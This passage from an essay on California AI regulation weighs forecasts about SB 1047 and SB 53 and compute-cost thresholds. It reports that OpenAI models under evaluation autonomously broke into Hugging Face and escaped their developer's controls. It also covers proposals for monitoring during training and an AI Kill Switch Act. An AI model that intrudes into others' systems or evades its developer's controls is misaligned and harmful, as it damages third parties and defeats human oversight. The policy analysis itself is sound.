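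Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state considered the Hugging Face attack to be below SB 53's reporting threshold. KQED explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. In July, Wiener told KQED that the law was "meaningful and impactful". In September, he told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047."

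He is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of several ways, including a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls. The attack fits both descriptions, and the definition did not require anyone to be hurt. OpenAI could have argued that the attack had not demonstrably increased the risk of a $500 million disaster, but that would have been hard to defend after its models had broken into another company.

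But earlier reporting would not have stopped the attack. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out by itself days before OpenAI traced them to its own test, so OpenAI could not have reported the attack while it was happening. SB 1047's security clause was mainly about keeping outsiders away from a model, so the bill probably would not have prevented the escape.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). According to Engadget, OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, in case they got past another organisation's security and compromised its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models circumventing a developer's own controls. (Engadget's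 statement that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024 must refer to SB 1047.) These duties would address the July failure more directly than SB 1047 did. If the legislature adopted them and left the rest of SB 53 alone, Mowshowitz's claim would be much harder to defend.

### Would opponents regret the veto?

After the veto of SB 1047, Mowshowitz warned that the bill's opponents would regret its defeat once rules on particular uses of AI multiplied. Hammond went further and predicted that California's next attempt would be a "SAG-AFTRA bill from hell", written to please the actors' union. When another commenter predicted that the bill would come back stronger, Mowshowitz replied that it would come back "wrong".

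SB 1047 came back in weaker form as SB 53, and the discrimination bills of 2025 failed. Hammond's forecast was mistaken. Mowshowitz had been less definite, listing ways Newsom's position might shift, including new political incentives and changes of mind among his advisers. His prediction that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a more comprehensive bill held up. Newsom signed SB 53, whose main duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

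Mowshowitz had also warned in August 2024 that if AI caused a disaster before any regulation was in place, opponents would like the resulting law "a hell of a lot less". No disaster on that scale had occurred by December 2026, but the federal response to powerful models was already harsher in some ways than SB 1047. Besides the export controls, Trump signed an order in June creating a voluntary 30-day review of new models before release. Its details are classified. Hashim reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that Ball was "fairly confident this is a mistake". After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act for models that escape their developers' control. Mowshowitz described the bill as short and straightforward.

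None of this is the use-based regulation he had predicted, and a California statute would not have stopped the White House from acting. Few opponents have expressed regret. OpenAI's request comes closest, but the company asked for a better SB 53 without endorsing the bill it had fought.

### The price of 10^26 operations

Mowshowitz made his most precise forecast in his August 2024 guide, where he was "very confident" that performing 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by 1 January 2027. He also presumed that 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, would cost less than $10 million.

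The first forecast was a safe one. Even Clark's higher estimate from mid-2024, for older chips, was $110 million, so prices had to fall by less than a tenth. The second required much more. His figure for fine-tuning, about $21 million, had to fall by more than half in roughly 30 months. If prices halved every 28 months, the cost in January 2027 would be

21 × 2^(−30/28) ≈ $10 million

and if they halved only every three years it would still be almost $12 million. A comparable estimate for the end of 2026 is hard to find, so the fine-tuning forecast remains open.

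MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out, while SB 53 was still in the legislature, that the bill has no minimum training cost. Cheaper computing therefore widens the reach of SB 53, whereas it would have narrowed the reach of SB 1047, which did have a minimum.
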